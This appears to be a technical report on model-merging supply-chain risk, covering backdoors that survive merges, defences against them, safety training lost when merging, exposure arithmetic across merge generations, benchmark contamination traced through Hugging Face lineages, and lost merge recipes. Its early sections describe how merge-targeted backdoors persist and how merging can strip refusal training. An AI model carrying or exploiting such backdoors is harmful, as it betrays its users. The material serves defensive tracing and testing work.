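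These backdoors don't show up in ordinary use. Under task arithmetic, the backdoored language model merge scored 74.4% on the flawed parent's own task, compared with 77.8% for a clean merge, and the two were within about one point of each other on the other two tasks. The image classifiers' accuracy changed by a fraction of a point. Some cruder backdoors also survive merging but are easy to notice. Yuan and colleagues tested one, originally made for image models, that succeeded on every triggered input after merging, but its parent scored 0% on its own task before merging, so anyone who tried that parent would have discarded it.

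The BadMerging backdoor worked nearly every time with six parents. When Pawlak and colleagues merged ten parents and gave the flawed model a coefficient of 0.1, the backdoor's success rate fell to 27% on one image dataset and 84% on another. The rates varied between runs, with standard deviations of 12 and 8 points, respectively. Their strengthened version of the backdoor brought the rates back up to 97% and nearly 100%. The same strengthening raised the success rate of the simplest kind of backdoor from under 1% to 12% and 29%. Results for one kind of backdoor are therefore a poor basis for a rule such as "any coefficient below 0.1 is safe".

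### What separates the two

Pawlak and colleagues attribute the difference in image models to what the trigger relies on. An ordinary backdoor's trigger is an arbitrary pattern, such as a white square, that has an effect only because of the flawed parent's fine-tuning. The whole backdoor is therefore in that parent's task vector and weakens as the vector's coefficient shrinks. Surviving triggers exploit a weakness that the shared base already had. Task arithmetic leaves the base at full strength, so a small coefficient does little to remove that weakness.

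The evidence for this comes from merges of only clean parents. Pawlak and colleagues found that the arbitrary patterns had no effect on these merges, while the other kind of trigger still worked. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same thing earlier. With no backdoor in any parent, such a trigger succeeded on 11% to 52% of images, depending on the dataset and the merging method. The rates were only 0.5% and 6% on the fine-tuned model alone. Fine-tuning had largely hidden the base model's weakness for that task, and merging exposed it again. The trigger succeeded most often with the methods TIES and RegMean, whose merges stay closest to the base.

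In the language model experiments, the strength of the backdoor seems to matter more. The weight changes that carried the backdoor were large enough that it still worked after the merge scaled them down. Yuan and colleagues also assume that these changes are nearly at right angles to those of the other parents, in which case the other parents' changes would do little to cancel them. This fits Song and Zheng's point about parents with large task vectors.

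A low coefficient justifies testing a merge later than other descendants, but not skipping it, because disclosures seldom include an analysis of which kind of backdoor is involved. If the trigger does exploit the shared base, even a complete list of the flawed model's descendants is too short, because other merges built on that base may also respond to the trigger, though probably less often.

### Defences during and after the merge

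The defences researchers have built into merging help only a little. Yang and colleagues developed a method that searches the parents' task vectors for changes that look like part of a backdoor and resets those weights to their values in the base. Users do not need to know which parent is flawed. Compared with existing merging methods, it lowered the attack success rate by 2 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 1%. After a cut of that size, a backdoor that had worked 70% of the time would still work 60 to 68% of the time.

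Pawlak and colleagues gave a model a simple backdoor of their own, calculated how it changed the weights, and subtracted that change from the merge, hoping that backdoors resemble one another. This lowered the BadMerging rate from 84% to about 66% on one dataset and from 27% to between 17% and 21% on the other, and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The rate for their strengthened backdoor stayed above 99% on the first dataset and fell from 97% to between 89% and 95% on the second.

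Adding more parents, even flawed ones, can sometimes help. According to Pawlak and colleagues, Arora and colleagues reported in 2024 that merging several backdoored models may cancel out their backdoors. Pawlak and colleagues doubt that this holds for triggers that exploit the shared base model. Relying on this effect would be unwise, since two language model backdoors both worked in the same merge.

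Treatment after the merge had mixed results in the tests by Yuan and colleagues:

- Fine-tuning the merge on 300 clean examples and then pruning it (removing a fifth of the weights in each layer) left the attack success rate at 100%.
- Having another language model reword every input, which can destroy a trigger, lowered the rate to between 38% and 45%. It also means an extra model call for each request.
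- Replacing suspicious words in the output with those of a second model removed the backdoor completely when it always produced the same phrase. When the backdoor reversed the model's answers instead, the rate stayed at about 70%. In the first case, accuracy at recognising hate speech also fell from 85% to 57%.

The fine-tuning result matters most for tracing because developers often fine-tune a merge before publishing it. Fine-tuning in a model's history is not evidence that an inherited backdoor is gone.

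### Lost safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, a process called safety alignment. Models that specialists build from a pretrained base often never receive this training, and further fine-tuning can weaken it in models that have had it. An early warning about merges came in a 2024 paper by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. It showed that a misaligned parent can make the merge unsafe, according to the summary in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

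A good parent can also improve the merged model. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) describes merges of two specialist models, one for medicine and one for finance, with Meta's aligned chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All three models come from the Llama-3-8B base. The table gives the share of safe answers on 659 prompts that testers wrote to provoke harmful output and on 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails benchmark.

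| Model | Provocative prompts | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 23% | 71% |
| Medical specialist | 30% | 68% |
| Finance specialist | 53% | 80% |
| Aligned chat model | 99% | 99% |
| Medical merge, task arithmetic | 98% | 99.7% |
| Finance merge, task arithmetic | 98% | 99.7% |
| Medical merge, slerp | 92% | 95% |
| Finance merge, slerp | 92% | 96% |

The task arithmetic merges used coefficients of 1, so the aligned model's changes were added in full. These merges also kept nearly all of the specialists' knowledge. The medical merge scored 61.3 on medical tests, compared with 61.4 for the specialist. Slerp, which scales both parents down, did worse on safety. The best slerp setting gave the specialist more weight in the middle layers and the chat model more weight in the first and last. When slerp used the same weights throughout the model, the medical merge answered 89% of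 the provocative prompts safely with a chat model weight of 0.7, and 79% with a weight of 0.3.

These specialists may have been easy to repair because of the kind of flaw they had. The medical model was about as unsafe as the untouched base, which suggests that it had never learned to refuse. If so, its task vector contains little that works against refusal, and adding the chat model's changes supplies the missing behavior. A parent deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests could behave quite differently in a merge, because its changes would directly oppose the aligned parent's.

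The repair does not always work, even with parents of this milder kind. In the same experiments, the researchers merged each of two specialists from the Qwen-2.5 family with that family's aligned chat model. The programming model became safer and could still program, but the mathematics model became less safe and worse at mathematics. The researchers suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights, which might explain the lost skill but would not explain the lost safety.

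When all the parents are aligned, the merged model usually is too. Zhe and colleagues took six aligned chat models from five families (Llama 2, Llama 3, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma), fine-tuned each on five ordinary tasks such as programming and arithmetic, and merged the results in pairs. In August 2026 they reported that none of the merged models gave a harmful answer to plainly worded harmful requests. Each merge used the aligned chat model as its shared base, so the safety training was in the base weights, which the merging coefficients don't reduce.

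*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar baseline for pairs of models whose shared base was an ordinary pretrained model. Each figure is the share of 520 harmful requests that a model answered harmfully.

| Family | First parent | Second parent | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 25.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% |

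Here both parents' changes included the safety training, and each merge stayed close to its parents. In the Mistral pair, by contrast, both parents answered more than a fifth of the harmful requests, and so did their merge. When all the parents share a weakness, there is no sound parent to dilute it.

### Protective traits dilute too

If only one parent has safety training, the merge can lose it the way it loses an ordinary backdoor, because averaging affects flaws and safeguards alike. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged chat models with their own pretrained bases to make the chat models less overconfident. They also measured safety with ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which a higher score is safer.

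| Weight of the chat model | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (chat model alone) | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0 (base alone) | 43.2 | 60.3 |

Merging in just 10% of the base model erased about two thirds of the gain in safety score from Gemma's chat training, and all of the gain from Qwen's. Other abilities held up far better. In a slerp merge with the same 10% of the base, Gemma scored 76.2 on a test of following instructions, compared with 77.1 for the chat model alone and 19.4 for the base. Someone chatting with this merge would probably have found it as good as the original chat model.

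The first step is surprisingly large, but this result rests on two models and one test. The medical models merged by slerp kept far more of their safety with a much larger share of an unaligned parent. Those experiments tested answers to harmful requests, while ToxiGen covers hateful statements about groups of people, so the two kinds of protection may well dilute at different rates. If so, a merged model could pass one safety test and still have lost the protection that another test measures.

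Hu and colleagues' results don't quite support their argument that such merges add no new risk because the base is already public and no merge can be less safe than the base. All nine Qwen merges scored 1 to 2.5 points below the Qwen base on ToxiGen. Several also scored higher than both parents on a test of hazardous knowledge, for example 62.5 against 60.8 for the base and 58.4 for the chat model. The differences are small and could be noise, but they give no support for assuming that a merge will be at least as safe as its worse parent. Hu and colleagues advise thorough safety testing of any merge made this way.

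A lineage search would not flag a merge like this. Pretrained bases normally lack safety training, so nobody would file a disclosure about it, and the chat model has no defect. The only warning is in the merge recipe, so it is worth checking whether the averaged parents include a pretrained model, or whether the coefficients keep much less than an aligned parent's full changes.

### Unsafe merges of safe parents

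Li and colleagues showed that merging two models can produce one that answers most harmful requests, even when both parents pass safety tests. If no one has disclosed a flaw in either parent, a search that starts from known flaws will miss the merge. A merge therefore needs its own safety tests, even if every parent has passed them.

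## How exposure grows when merges are merged again

People often use a finished merge as a parent in another merge. Each round can bring in ancestors that the new publisher never chose and may not know about. The resulting exposure has two measures, the chance that at least one ancestor is flawed and the share of the final weights that comes from a particular flawed ancestor. Repeated merging tends to raise that chance, but it doesn't always lower the share.

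### The chance of a flawed ancestor

Suppose a model has n different ancestors, and each has a flaw with probability p, independently of the others. Each ancestor is sound with probability 1 − p, so all of them are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is flawed is therefore:

exposure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, a value used only for illustration, the chance is about 2% for two ancestors, 7.7% for eight and 13.1% for fourteen. A model produced by three rounds of two-parent merging can be counted as having eight or fourteen ancestors, since it descends from eight original fine-tunes through six intermediate merges. The count is eight if flaws come only from training, and fourteen if the intermediate merges can have flaws of their own, such as an unsafe file or a safety failure that merging created.

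| Rounds of merging | Original fine-tunes | Exposure from these alone | All ancestors | Exposure from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9% | 6 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.7% | 14 | 13.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 27.5% | 62 | 46.4% |

The counts leave out the shared base, because a flaw there would affect the whole family anyway. On the same assumption, Legion V2.1 would have an exposure of 22% from its twenty source models and five intermediate ones, before counting any ancestors of the twenty.

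The formula counts each distinct model once, so if one popular fine-tune fills two of the eight places in the family tree, n is seven and the exposure falls to 6.8%. But shared ancestors also make many models fail together. If 100 merges have eight ancestors each and no two merges share an ancestor, about eight of the merges will have a flawed ancestor, and at least one almost certainly will. If all 100 have the same eight ancestors, the average is still about eight, but 92% of the time none has a flawed ancestor and 8% of the time all of them do. Keeping a second merge as a fallback then gives little protection.

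The number of generations behind a model is a poor guide to n. A model made by five successive fine-tunes has only five ancestors, while one made by five rounds of merging with no shared ancestors can have 62. Horwitz and colleagues found lines of five or more steps behind over 5% of language models, but those steps include fine-tuning and quantization as well as merging. Quantization rarely adds more than one step to a line, because 99.41% of the quantized models in their data had no children.

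Models with long histories also account for little actual use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), annotators recorded how developers had made 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. These models accounted for about half of all downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Models with two or more rounds of derivation received 7% of the sample's downloads. Merges received 3.8% in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025. Hobbyists' merges of merges seldom become that popular, so the sample probably leaves out most of them.

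### How much of an ancestor remains

For linear merges, the contribution share of a distant ancestor follows from substitution. Suppose M is a merge of X and Y, and both of those are merges that include model A:

M = c₁X + c₂Y

X = a₁A + a₂B

Y = g₁A + g₂C

Replacing X and Y in the first line with their own recipes gives:

M = (c₁a₁ + c₂g₁)A + c₁a₂B + c₂g₂C

Two paths lead from A to M, one through X and one through Y. Each path adds one term to A's share, and each term is the product of the shares along that path. The same substitution works for any number of generations, so the general rule is:

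share of A in M = the sum, over all paths from A to M, of the product of the shares along each path

A flawed model's share after repeated merging depends on the other models in each merge. If someone merges a flawed model equally with a clean one, then merges the result equally with a second clean model, and that result equally with a third, a single path of three steps leads back to the flawed model. Its share is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If instead two people each merge the flawed model equally with a different clean one, and a third person merges the two results equally, there are two paths. Each contributes 0.5 × 0.5, so the flawed model's share is 50%. The last merge does not dilute the flawed model at all, even though the two models it combines have different names and come from different people.

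The rule also works one generation at a time. An ancestor's share in a merge is the weighted average of its shares in the merge's parents. That average can't be higher than the share in the most exposed parent, and it is lower only if another parent has a smaller share.

Counting generations is therefore not enough to show that a flaw has faded. A low share is not enough either, because some backdoors built for merging still worked at a coefficient of 0.1, which is lower than the 12.5% share in the first case.

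### Where the formula breaks

Slerp merges of similar models follow the path-sum rule closely, but other methods can depart from it a long way.

With task arithmetic, a flaw can grow. Suppose two merges each add A's changes to the base with a coefficient of 1, and a third merge adds the changes from both, again with coefficients of 1. The third model then contains A's changes at double their original size. The sum over paths still gives the correct factor, 2, as long as all three recipes measure changes from the same base, but that factor can no longer be read as A's share of the model.

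TIES can keep a change at full strength through several rounds of merging, or delete it in one. In the earlier example, a weight has a change of +0.20 in parent A and −0.10 in parent B. Without trimming or scaling, TIES keeps A's +0.20. If the next partner has a change of −0.15, TIES keeps the +0.20 again because it is larger, whereas two equal linear merges would have left a quarter of it. If the next partner has −0.25 instead, TIES removes A's change at that position entirely.

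DARE matches the formula only on average. At a density of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.5, each round either deletes a change or doubles and then halves it. After three rounds, each with a new partner, about one position in eight has A's change at full strength and the others have none of it. The average is 12.5%, as in a linear merge, but a linear merge keeps 12.5% of the change at every position. A flaw that depends on many weights acting together might respond differently to the two methods.

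Layer stacking requires calculating an ancestor's share separately for each layer. If an ancestor influenced only the last quarter of a merge's layers and the next recipe copies just those layers, the ancestor's share goes up.

Fine-tuning between merges is the hardest step to quantify. The fine-tuned model starts as a complete copy of its parent, so an ancestor's nominal share stays the same. Training then changes the model, which may weaken a flaw or leave it working as before.

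### What happens when people keep merging

Controlled experiments on repeated merging have mostly measured benchmark scores. In *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) started with three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B: a general instruction model, a mathematics model and the chat model OpenChat. In each round, they used slerp to merge pairs of the best models so far and added the results to the pool. The best original model averaged 66.28 on three benchmarks. The best merge scored 66.84 after one round and 68.72 after two, but no third-round merge beat that.

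The researchers compare the stalled line to inbreeding and explain the stall by model kinship, the similarity between two models' task vectors. The three original models were almost unrelated, with similarities between −0.02 and 0.05. In the second round, the similarities between merging partners were 0.57 to 0.93. Shared ancestry is enough to cause such a jump. If three parents' task vectors are equally long and at right angles, two merges that each combine two of the parents in equal parts, and have one parent in common, have a similarity of 0.5. When the researchers chose a less similar partner (0.24) in the third round, the result reached 69.06.

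The same team examined merges other people had published, including the two main lines behind *yamshadow experiment28-7B*, then among the highest-ranked merges on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Scores rose quickly at first, then levelled off, and kinship rose along with them. Late merges in a successful line therefore resemble the second case above more than the first. The models being merged are close relatives, so a flawed ancestor of one is likely to be an ancestor of the other, and another round of merging would dilute the flaw very little.

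The order of merging also matters. Hu, Yao and colleagues merged the three original models one after another in three different orders and got averages of 58.8, 68.1 and 61.4. If each step weights its two inputs equally, the last model added contributes 50% and the other two contribute 25% each. All three results would have the same list of original models. These experiments support the arithmetic of shared ancestry, but they can't show how fast a particular flaw fades because they didn't track a known backdoor across generations.

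### One model behind several families

The January 2024 Open LLM Leaderboard discussion *Flagging models with incorrect tags* shows how quickly one model can become an ancestor of many others. A volunteer, adamo1139, had complained that people were filling the leaderboard with a "merge of a merge of a merge", and listed 13 models that lacked a merge tag, with their known ancestry. At least five of the 13 descended from a single model, Marcoroni-7B-v3.

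| Descendant | Route from Marcoroni-7B-v3 | Share if every merge was equal |
|---|---|---|
| supermario-v2 | a merge with two other models | 33% |
| NeuralMarcoro14-7B | a merge with Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1, then a model built on it | 50% |
| Turdus | a fine-tune of NeuralMarcoro14-7B | 50% |
| jaskier-7b-dpo | a merge with Seraph-7B, named mindy-7b-v2, then a model built on it | 50% |
| jaskier-7b-dpo-v2 | the same merge, then another model built on it | 50% |

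The shares are hypothetical because the list gives parents but not coefficients. They could also be too low, because Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 is itself a merge, judging by its name. If any of its ancestors came from Marcoroni-7B-v3, the share in NeuralMarcoro14-7B and Turdus would be higher.

The graph shows how far a flaw in Marcoroni-7B-v3 could have reached, not that the model had one, and adamo1139 deliberately left accusations of contamination out of the list. A warning about such a flaw would have concerned models from several publishers, and only one of the five, NeuralMarcoro14-7B, has a name that hints at the connection. Someone who merged Turdus with jaskier-7b-dpo to combine two different families would again have had about half of Marcoroni-7B-v3 in the result.

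### Test questions that spread from model to model

Benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is the best-documented flaw in these families.

In the clearest case, UDKai published Garrulus, a version of NeuralMarcoro14-7B that its developer had "intentionally contaminated" with slightly altered questions from Winogrande, a benchmark of puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to. In *so whats the hypothesis?*, fblgit asked why, and the developer answered that they had trained the model that dominated the leaderboard on 1,200 such puzzles. Scores rose on Winogrande and three other benchmarks. A later model, Turdus, was trained with one pass through the puzzles instead of two, and in *udkai_Turdus* hromi called it "less contaminated".

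Other people then merged Turdus. *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, a request to the leaderboard's operators, lists a slerp merge made from Turdus, as well as a group of models from the account leveldevai that were successive merges using Turdus. The user who filed it wrote that every model of this size with a better average than NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. That user was judging from published ancestry and had not tested each model, but the original contamination is unusually certain because the developer admitted it.

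Contamination also makes a model more likely to become a parent, because it raises scores and people who merge models to climb a leaderboard look for high-scoring parents. As a result, p can be much higher among popular parents than across the hub, and using the hub average in the exposure formula then underestimates exposure.

It is less clear how much of the gain was false. One participant in fblgit's discussion argued that difficult language puzzles might teach a model to understand questions better, which would help on other benchmarks. They proposed training a second model on the same number of new puzzles of the same kind. If its scores on the other benchmarks rose as much, the leaked questions themselves would not explain those gains.

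In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, natolambert reported that UltraFeedback, a widely used training dataset, accidentally included prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Developers had already trained Zephyr-7b-beta on the dataset. A moderator asked for a list of affected models and later closed the discussion for inactivity. Two models trained on the same dataset can have the same flaw even if neither descends from the other, which violates the formula's assumption of independence.

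In a leaderboard discussion about the model MistralTrix-v1, the user kno10 tried to trace TruthfulQA questions through a whole chain:

1. The training dataset Nectar apparently contained questions from TruthfulQA.
2. A developer trained LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO on Nectar.
3. The merge trinity-v1 included LeoScorpius.
4. Go-bruins-v2.1.1 was a derivative of trinity-v1.
5. Quantum-dpo-v0.1 was a derivative of go-bruins-v2.1.1.
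6. The merge GML-Mistral-merged-v1 included a quantum model.
7. CultriX fine-tuned that merge to make MistralTrix-v1.

According to adamo1139's list, neuronovo-7B-v0.2 came from MistralTrix-v1, and neuronovo-7B-v0.3 came from v0.2, which puts v0.3 seven steps below LeoScorpius.

One link in the chain is uncertain because GML-Mistral-merged-v1's page named quantum-v0.01 as a parent, while kno10's evidence was a screenshot about quantum-dpo-v0.1. The two may be closely related or even the same model, but kno10 did not show this. The evidence against the merge's other parent, mistral-7b-dpo-v5, was even weaker. Kno10 could not find out why the leaderboard had flagged it and inferred contamination because its scores were similar to those of a suspect merge.

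Habib's *flag model* shows that the leaderboard's code stored each flag as a model's name and a link to a discussion, with no explanation. For both of GML-Mistral-merged-v1's parents, the linked discussion no longer gave a reason for the flag. A Hugging Face representative thought that someone had either linked the wrong page or edited a comment afterwards.

CultriX objected to presuming a model contaminated because of its ancestry, but accepted that MistralTrix-v1 would be contaminated if the chain was right. An earlier suspicion about the model had proved false, because the training code CultriX had published did not use the dataset in question. The representative replied that MistralTrix-v1 had no flag and was hidden only because the leaderboard hid merges by default. Stopping there was reasonable. The chain justified a contamination test, which kno10 also recommended, but even a complete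 chain would not show how much memorised material had survived two merges. If both were equal two-way merges, LeoScorpius's share in MistralTrix-v1 would be 25%.

Broader evidence suggests that related models get similar scores. Horwitz and colleagues studied a family of 17,500 models around Mistral-7B, of which only 300 had known TruthfulQA scores. They estimated a model's score by averaging those of its five nearest relatives. The estimates were off by about 3 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignored ancestry. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) used the ancestry of up to 2,934 models, including merges, to predict results on six other benchmarks. Using ancestry raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. Neither result can distinguish inherited skill from inherited contamination,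 since both would make relatives score alike.

### A stray word in the output

In another suspected case, users of several merged models found the text INST scattered through the answers, often many times in a row. INST is part of the marker that encloses a user's instructions in Mistral's chat format, and it should never appear in a reply.

The common factor seemed to be NeuralTrix-7B-dpo. Slayery, in *INST problem?*, asked whether OGNO-7B had the same fault as all the other models with traces of NeuralTrix. Another participant made a quantized copy, found the fault in it, and suggested looking for the root model. The publisher of *NeuTrixOmniBe-DPO* marked that model as not for use because of the same bug. It is a slerp merge of NeuralTrix-7B-dpo and one other model, each with an average share of about 50%. The publisher then trained the merge further, and the fault was present afterwards.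 *NeuTrix7000-7b-DPO* has the same parents, merge settings and warning, so it adds little independent evidence. Stark2008, in *INST*, reported the fault in a merge of NeuralTrix-7B-dpo, a later jaskier model and another version of NeuralTrix.

All this fits a flaw that passes through the weights, but there are other explanations. Slayery had noticed the fault only in quantized copies. In *INST spamming issue*, Varkoyote found it in another model and recalled the same trouble with experiment26 and a few other high-ranked models. That model's publisher then discovered that the original had no chat template, so the quantized copy had none either. The publisher could not reproduce the fault in the original with a default template. A missing template could also pass from model to model, and it would be much easier to repair than a flaw in the weights.

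A fair test would run NeuralTrix-7B-dpo, its descendants and some unrelated Mistral models, all unquantized and with the same correct template. If only NeuralTrix and its descendants still produced the stray text, the weights would be the likely cause. If the text disappeared from every model, the next things to check would be the templates and the conversion to quantized files.

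## Where a merge recipe is recorded and where it gets lost

Kno10 could trace MistralTrix-v1's ancestry only as far back as publishers had recorded each model's parents. A merge made with mergekit starts with a full record, because the program can't run without a recipe. Several copies of that recipe then end up on the hub page, most of them incomplete.

### From the merging tool to the hub page

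After a merge, mergekit saves two text files beside the weights: `mergekit_config.yml`, which contains the recipe, and `README.md`, the draft model card. In mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq*, which a bot uploaded as a complete folder, the recipe file takes up 433 bytes of a 16.1-gigabyte repository.

Goddard (2024) wrote the code that drafts the model card. The card's text names the merging method, lists the models and reproduces the full recipe. In the metadata block above the text, the code lists the parents under `base_model`, puts `mergekit` and `merge` under `tags`, and names the software library. It doesn't fill in a licence or the merge's relation to its parents, so the publisher has to add those.

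Hugging Face links models using their metadata, not the card's text. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, `base_model` can hold one model identifier or a list, and a merge should list at least two. The parents then appear on the merge's page, and users can search for all models that list a particular parent. Another field, `base_model_relation`, describes the link as `adapter`, `merge`, `quantized` or `finetune`. If the publisher leaves it empty, the site infers the relation.

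The documentation doesn't explain how this inference works, but the number of listed parents seems to matter. A Hugging Face employee, victor, proposed a card edit titled *2 base models = a nice merge UI on the model page*, which suggests that listing two parents is enough for the page to show a merge. If so, a merge whose metadata lists only one of its parents may look like a fine-tune. Some merges do have only one parent. In *merging-4*, appvoid stacked three overlapping blocks of layers from palmer-003, and the page correctly shows only that model.

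Publishers who set the relation themselves can get it wrong. Snider and Virgil, in *docs*, corrected a case where the metadata described a fine-tune as quantized. Because quantized copies rarely have children, a search might skip looking for them to save time, and such a mistake could then make it miss the fine-tune's children.

Hugging Face also generates tags from the metadata. For example, a quantized copy of a model called owner/name gets the tag `base_model:quantized:owner/name`. These tags repeat the `base_model` field, so they can't independently confirm a parent. A publisher may also add the parents' names as ordinary tags, which can still be there when the `base_model` field is empty.

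### Two fields called base_model

The `base_model` field means different things in a mergekit recipe and in Hugging Face metadata. In a recipe, it holds only one model, whose role depends on the merging method.

| Where the field appears | What `base_model` names |
|---|---|
| Slerp recipe | one of the two parents |
| Task arithmetic, TIES or DARE recipe | the model from which the method measures the others' changes |
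| Linear averaging recipe | a model with no effect on the averaging |
| Mixture-of-experts recipe | the model that supplies the attention blocks and other shared parts |
| Hugging Face metadata | every parent |

Software that builds a parent list by copying only a recipe's `base_model` field can lose parents. For example, Walmart-the-bag's Misted-7B is a slerp merge of two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, OpenHermes-2-Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-SlimOrca. Its recipe lists both under `models` but gives only OpenHermes as `base_model`, so the copied list would omit SlimOrca. A warning about SlimOrca would then never reach Misted-7B's users, even though SlimOrca supplies about 32% of the merge (t = 0.32).

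The correct parent list combines `base_model` with everything under `models` and removes duplicates. Goddard's code does this for the metadata. For the card's text, the code has a special case that includes a slerp recipe's `base_model` in the list of merged models. With other methods, the text mentions the base in a separate sentence and omits it from that list, so a program that reads only the list would miss a base such as L-BASE-V1, whose weights Legion V2.1 is built on.

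Parents can also appear elsewhere in a recipe. The recipe for MaziyarPanahi's *Misted-7B-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-slerp* assigns layers to models, so it lists the parents under `slices` and has no `models` field. A recipe can also attach an adapter to a parent or take the merged model's tokenizer from a named model. Software that reads recipes should check all these places.

Another problem with Misted-7B is that its metadata gives the language, licence, task and benchmark scores but has no `base_model` field. Walmart-the-bag's page for the model lists three quantized copies but no parents, even though the card's text includes the recipe. In a graph built from metadata alone, Misted-7B would appear as a founder, like a pretrained model.

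The omission led to a dispute when the Open LLM Leaderboard flagged the model for lacking the `merge` tag. In *False Flagging*, Walmart-the-bag objected that the tag had not existed when the model came out. A leaderboard representative quoted the recipe from the card and offered to remove the flag once the metadata was correct. Both had a point, but adding the tag would only have identified Misted-7B as a merge, and its parents would still have been missing from the metadata.

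### Parents in local folders

A recipe can refer to a parent by its Hugging Face identifier or by the path of a folder on the user's computer. Only identifiers work as links on the site, so Goddard's code decides which kind it has before adding a parent to the metadata:

1. If the path starts with `/` or `~`, or contains more than one slash, the code treats it as a local folder and leaves it out.
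2. Otherwise, if the computer has no folder at that path, the code assumes the path is an identifier and lists it.
3. If there is such a folder, the code asks Hugging Face whether a model with that name exists and lists it only if the answer is yes.

The last step can add a false parent if an unrelated model on the site has the same name as the folder. Perhaps more often, the first step discards a real parent, because people also merge models they have already downloaded.

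bruhzair, in *prototype0.4x97*, merged four 70-billion-weight models, all from a download cache. Every path starts with `/workspace/cache/`, so Goddard's rule would leave the parent list empty. But the folders in a Hugging Face cache have systematic names. One of these paths contains `models--nbeerbower--Llama3.1-Gutenberg-Doppel-70B`, which gives the owner and the model, followed by a long code for the exact version, known as a commit. A program can convert all four paths back into identifiers. It would then have a more precise record than most recipes provide, because it would know which version of each parent went into the merge.

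A made-up folder name in a merge recipe doesn't identify the parent model. For example, the label `SFT-v1` in the recipes from *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* shows that another parent exists, but readers can't trace it unless the publisher explains the name or someone identifies the model from its weights.

### Intermediate merges that nobody uploads

Merging in several stages can hide parents even if every original model is public. The documentation of *mergekit-multi*, mergekit's command for such merges, includes this example:

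1. `first-merge` is an equal average of Mistral-7B-v0.1 and BioMistral-7B.
2. `second-merge` combines `first-merge` and Hermes-2-Pro-Mistral-7B by slerp, halfway between the two.
3. The final merge uses `dare_ties` to combine `second-merge` and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, each with a coefficient of 0.5, and measures changes from Mistral-7B-v0.1.

Four public models go into the result. The command saves intermediate merges in a folder the user chooses (`./intermediates` in the documentation). The path `./intermediates/second-merge` has two slashes, so Goddard's rule would drop it from the final card, which would list only Mistral-7B-v0.1 and OpenHermes-2.5.

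Hermes-2-Pro and BioMistral would both be missing. If the sign election in the last stage discarded nothing, their changes would enter the final model with factors of 0.25 and 0.125, which are large enough to matter. The recipes that name them are in the folders of the intermediate merges, on the publisher's computer.

This loss breaks the graph, because no model on the site connects the final merge to the two missing ancestors. The publisher can prevent this by uploading the intermediate merges or the complete multi-stage file. Crediting the source models also helps. Tarek07 named all twenty on Legion V2.1's card, so its users can be warned if any of them has a flaw, although the card doesn't give each model's share of the merge.

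A vague description is much less useful. In *Misted v2 7B*, Walmart-the-bag wrote that the model came from combining "several mistral models" with Misted-7B by slerp. Ordinary slerp takes two models at a time, so there was probably at least one intermediate merge. The description names Misted-7B as a parent but gives no way to find the others.

### Cards that people edit

A publisher who rewrites the draft card can easily delete the parent list. The separate recipe file usually survives because changing `README.md` doesn't affect it. Anyone can then use the recipe file to restore the list.

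An automated account called librarian-bot proposes adding missing parents to the metadata of some models. In *Librarian Bot*, it read the recipe file of a merge called frankenslerp and proposed adding its two parents, Garrulus and NeuralBeagle14-7B. UDKai had deliberately trained Garrulus on altered benchmark questions. Before the correction, a search of the `base_model` field for Garrulus's descendants would have missed frankenslerp. A search of the publisher's tags would have found it, because they included both parents' names.

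The model's owner still has to accept such a correction. AI-B closed another Librarian Bot request after it conflicted with other changes to the same card. Hugging Face has also asked volunteers to propose metadata corrections by hand, as Bin Adil and Aamir recount.

Manual editing can also move information to a field that other software doesn't read. In the edit history of a quantized copy, Suparious mentions a field called `merged_models`, which Hugging Face's documentation doesn't list. If someone makes a quantized copy of a merge and pastes in the merge's entire card, the copy seems to be a second merge of the same parents. A warning about one of those parents would still reach it, but a warning about a flaw that the merge itself created would not. The quantized copy should list the merge as its parent, and a separate field such as `merged_models` could hold the earlier ancestors.

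If the publisher removes the parents' names from the metadata, text and tags and also deletes the recipe file, readers can no longer identify the parents from the merge's page.

### Parents that disappear or change their names

When a model is deleted, its name stays in its children's metadata, so a search that starts from the deleted model can still find them. But the deleted model's own card, which listed its parents, is gone. Suppose model B descends from A, and C descends from B. If B's owner deletes B, a search from B still finds C, but a search from A may not. An older copy of the site's metadata can restore the missing link, as can a quantized copy of B whose card repeats the recipe.

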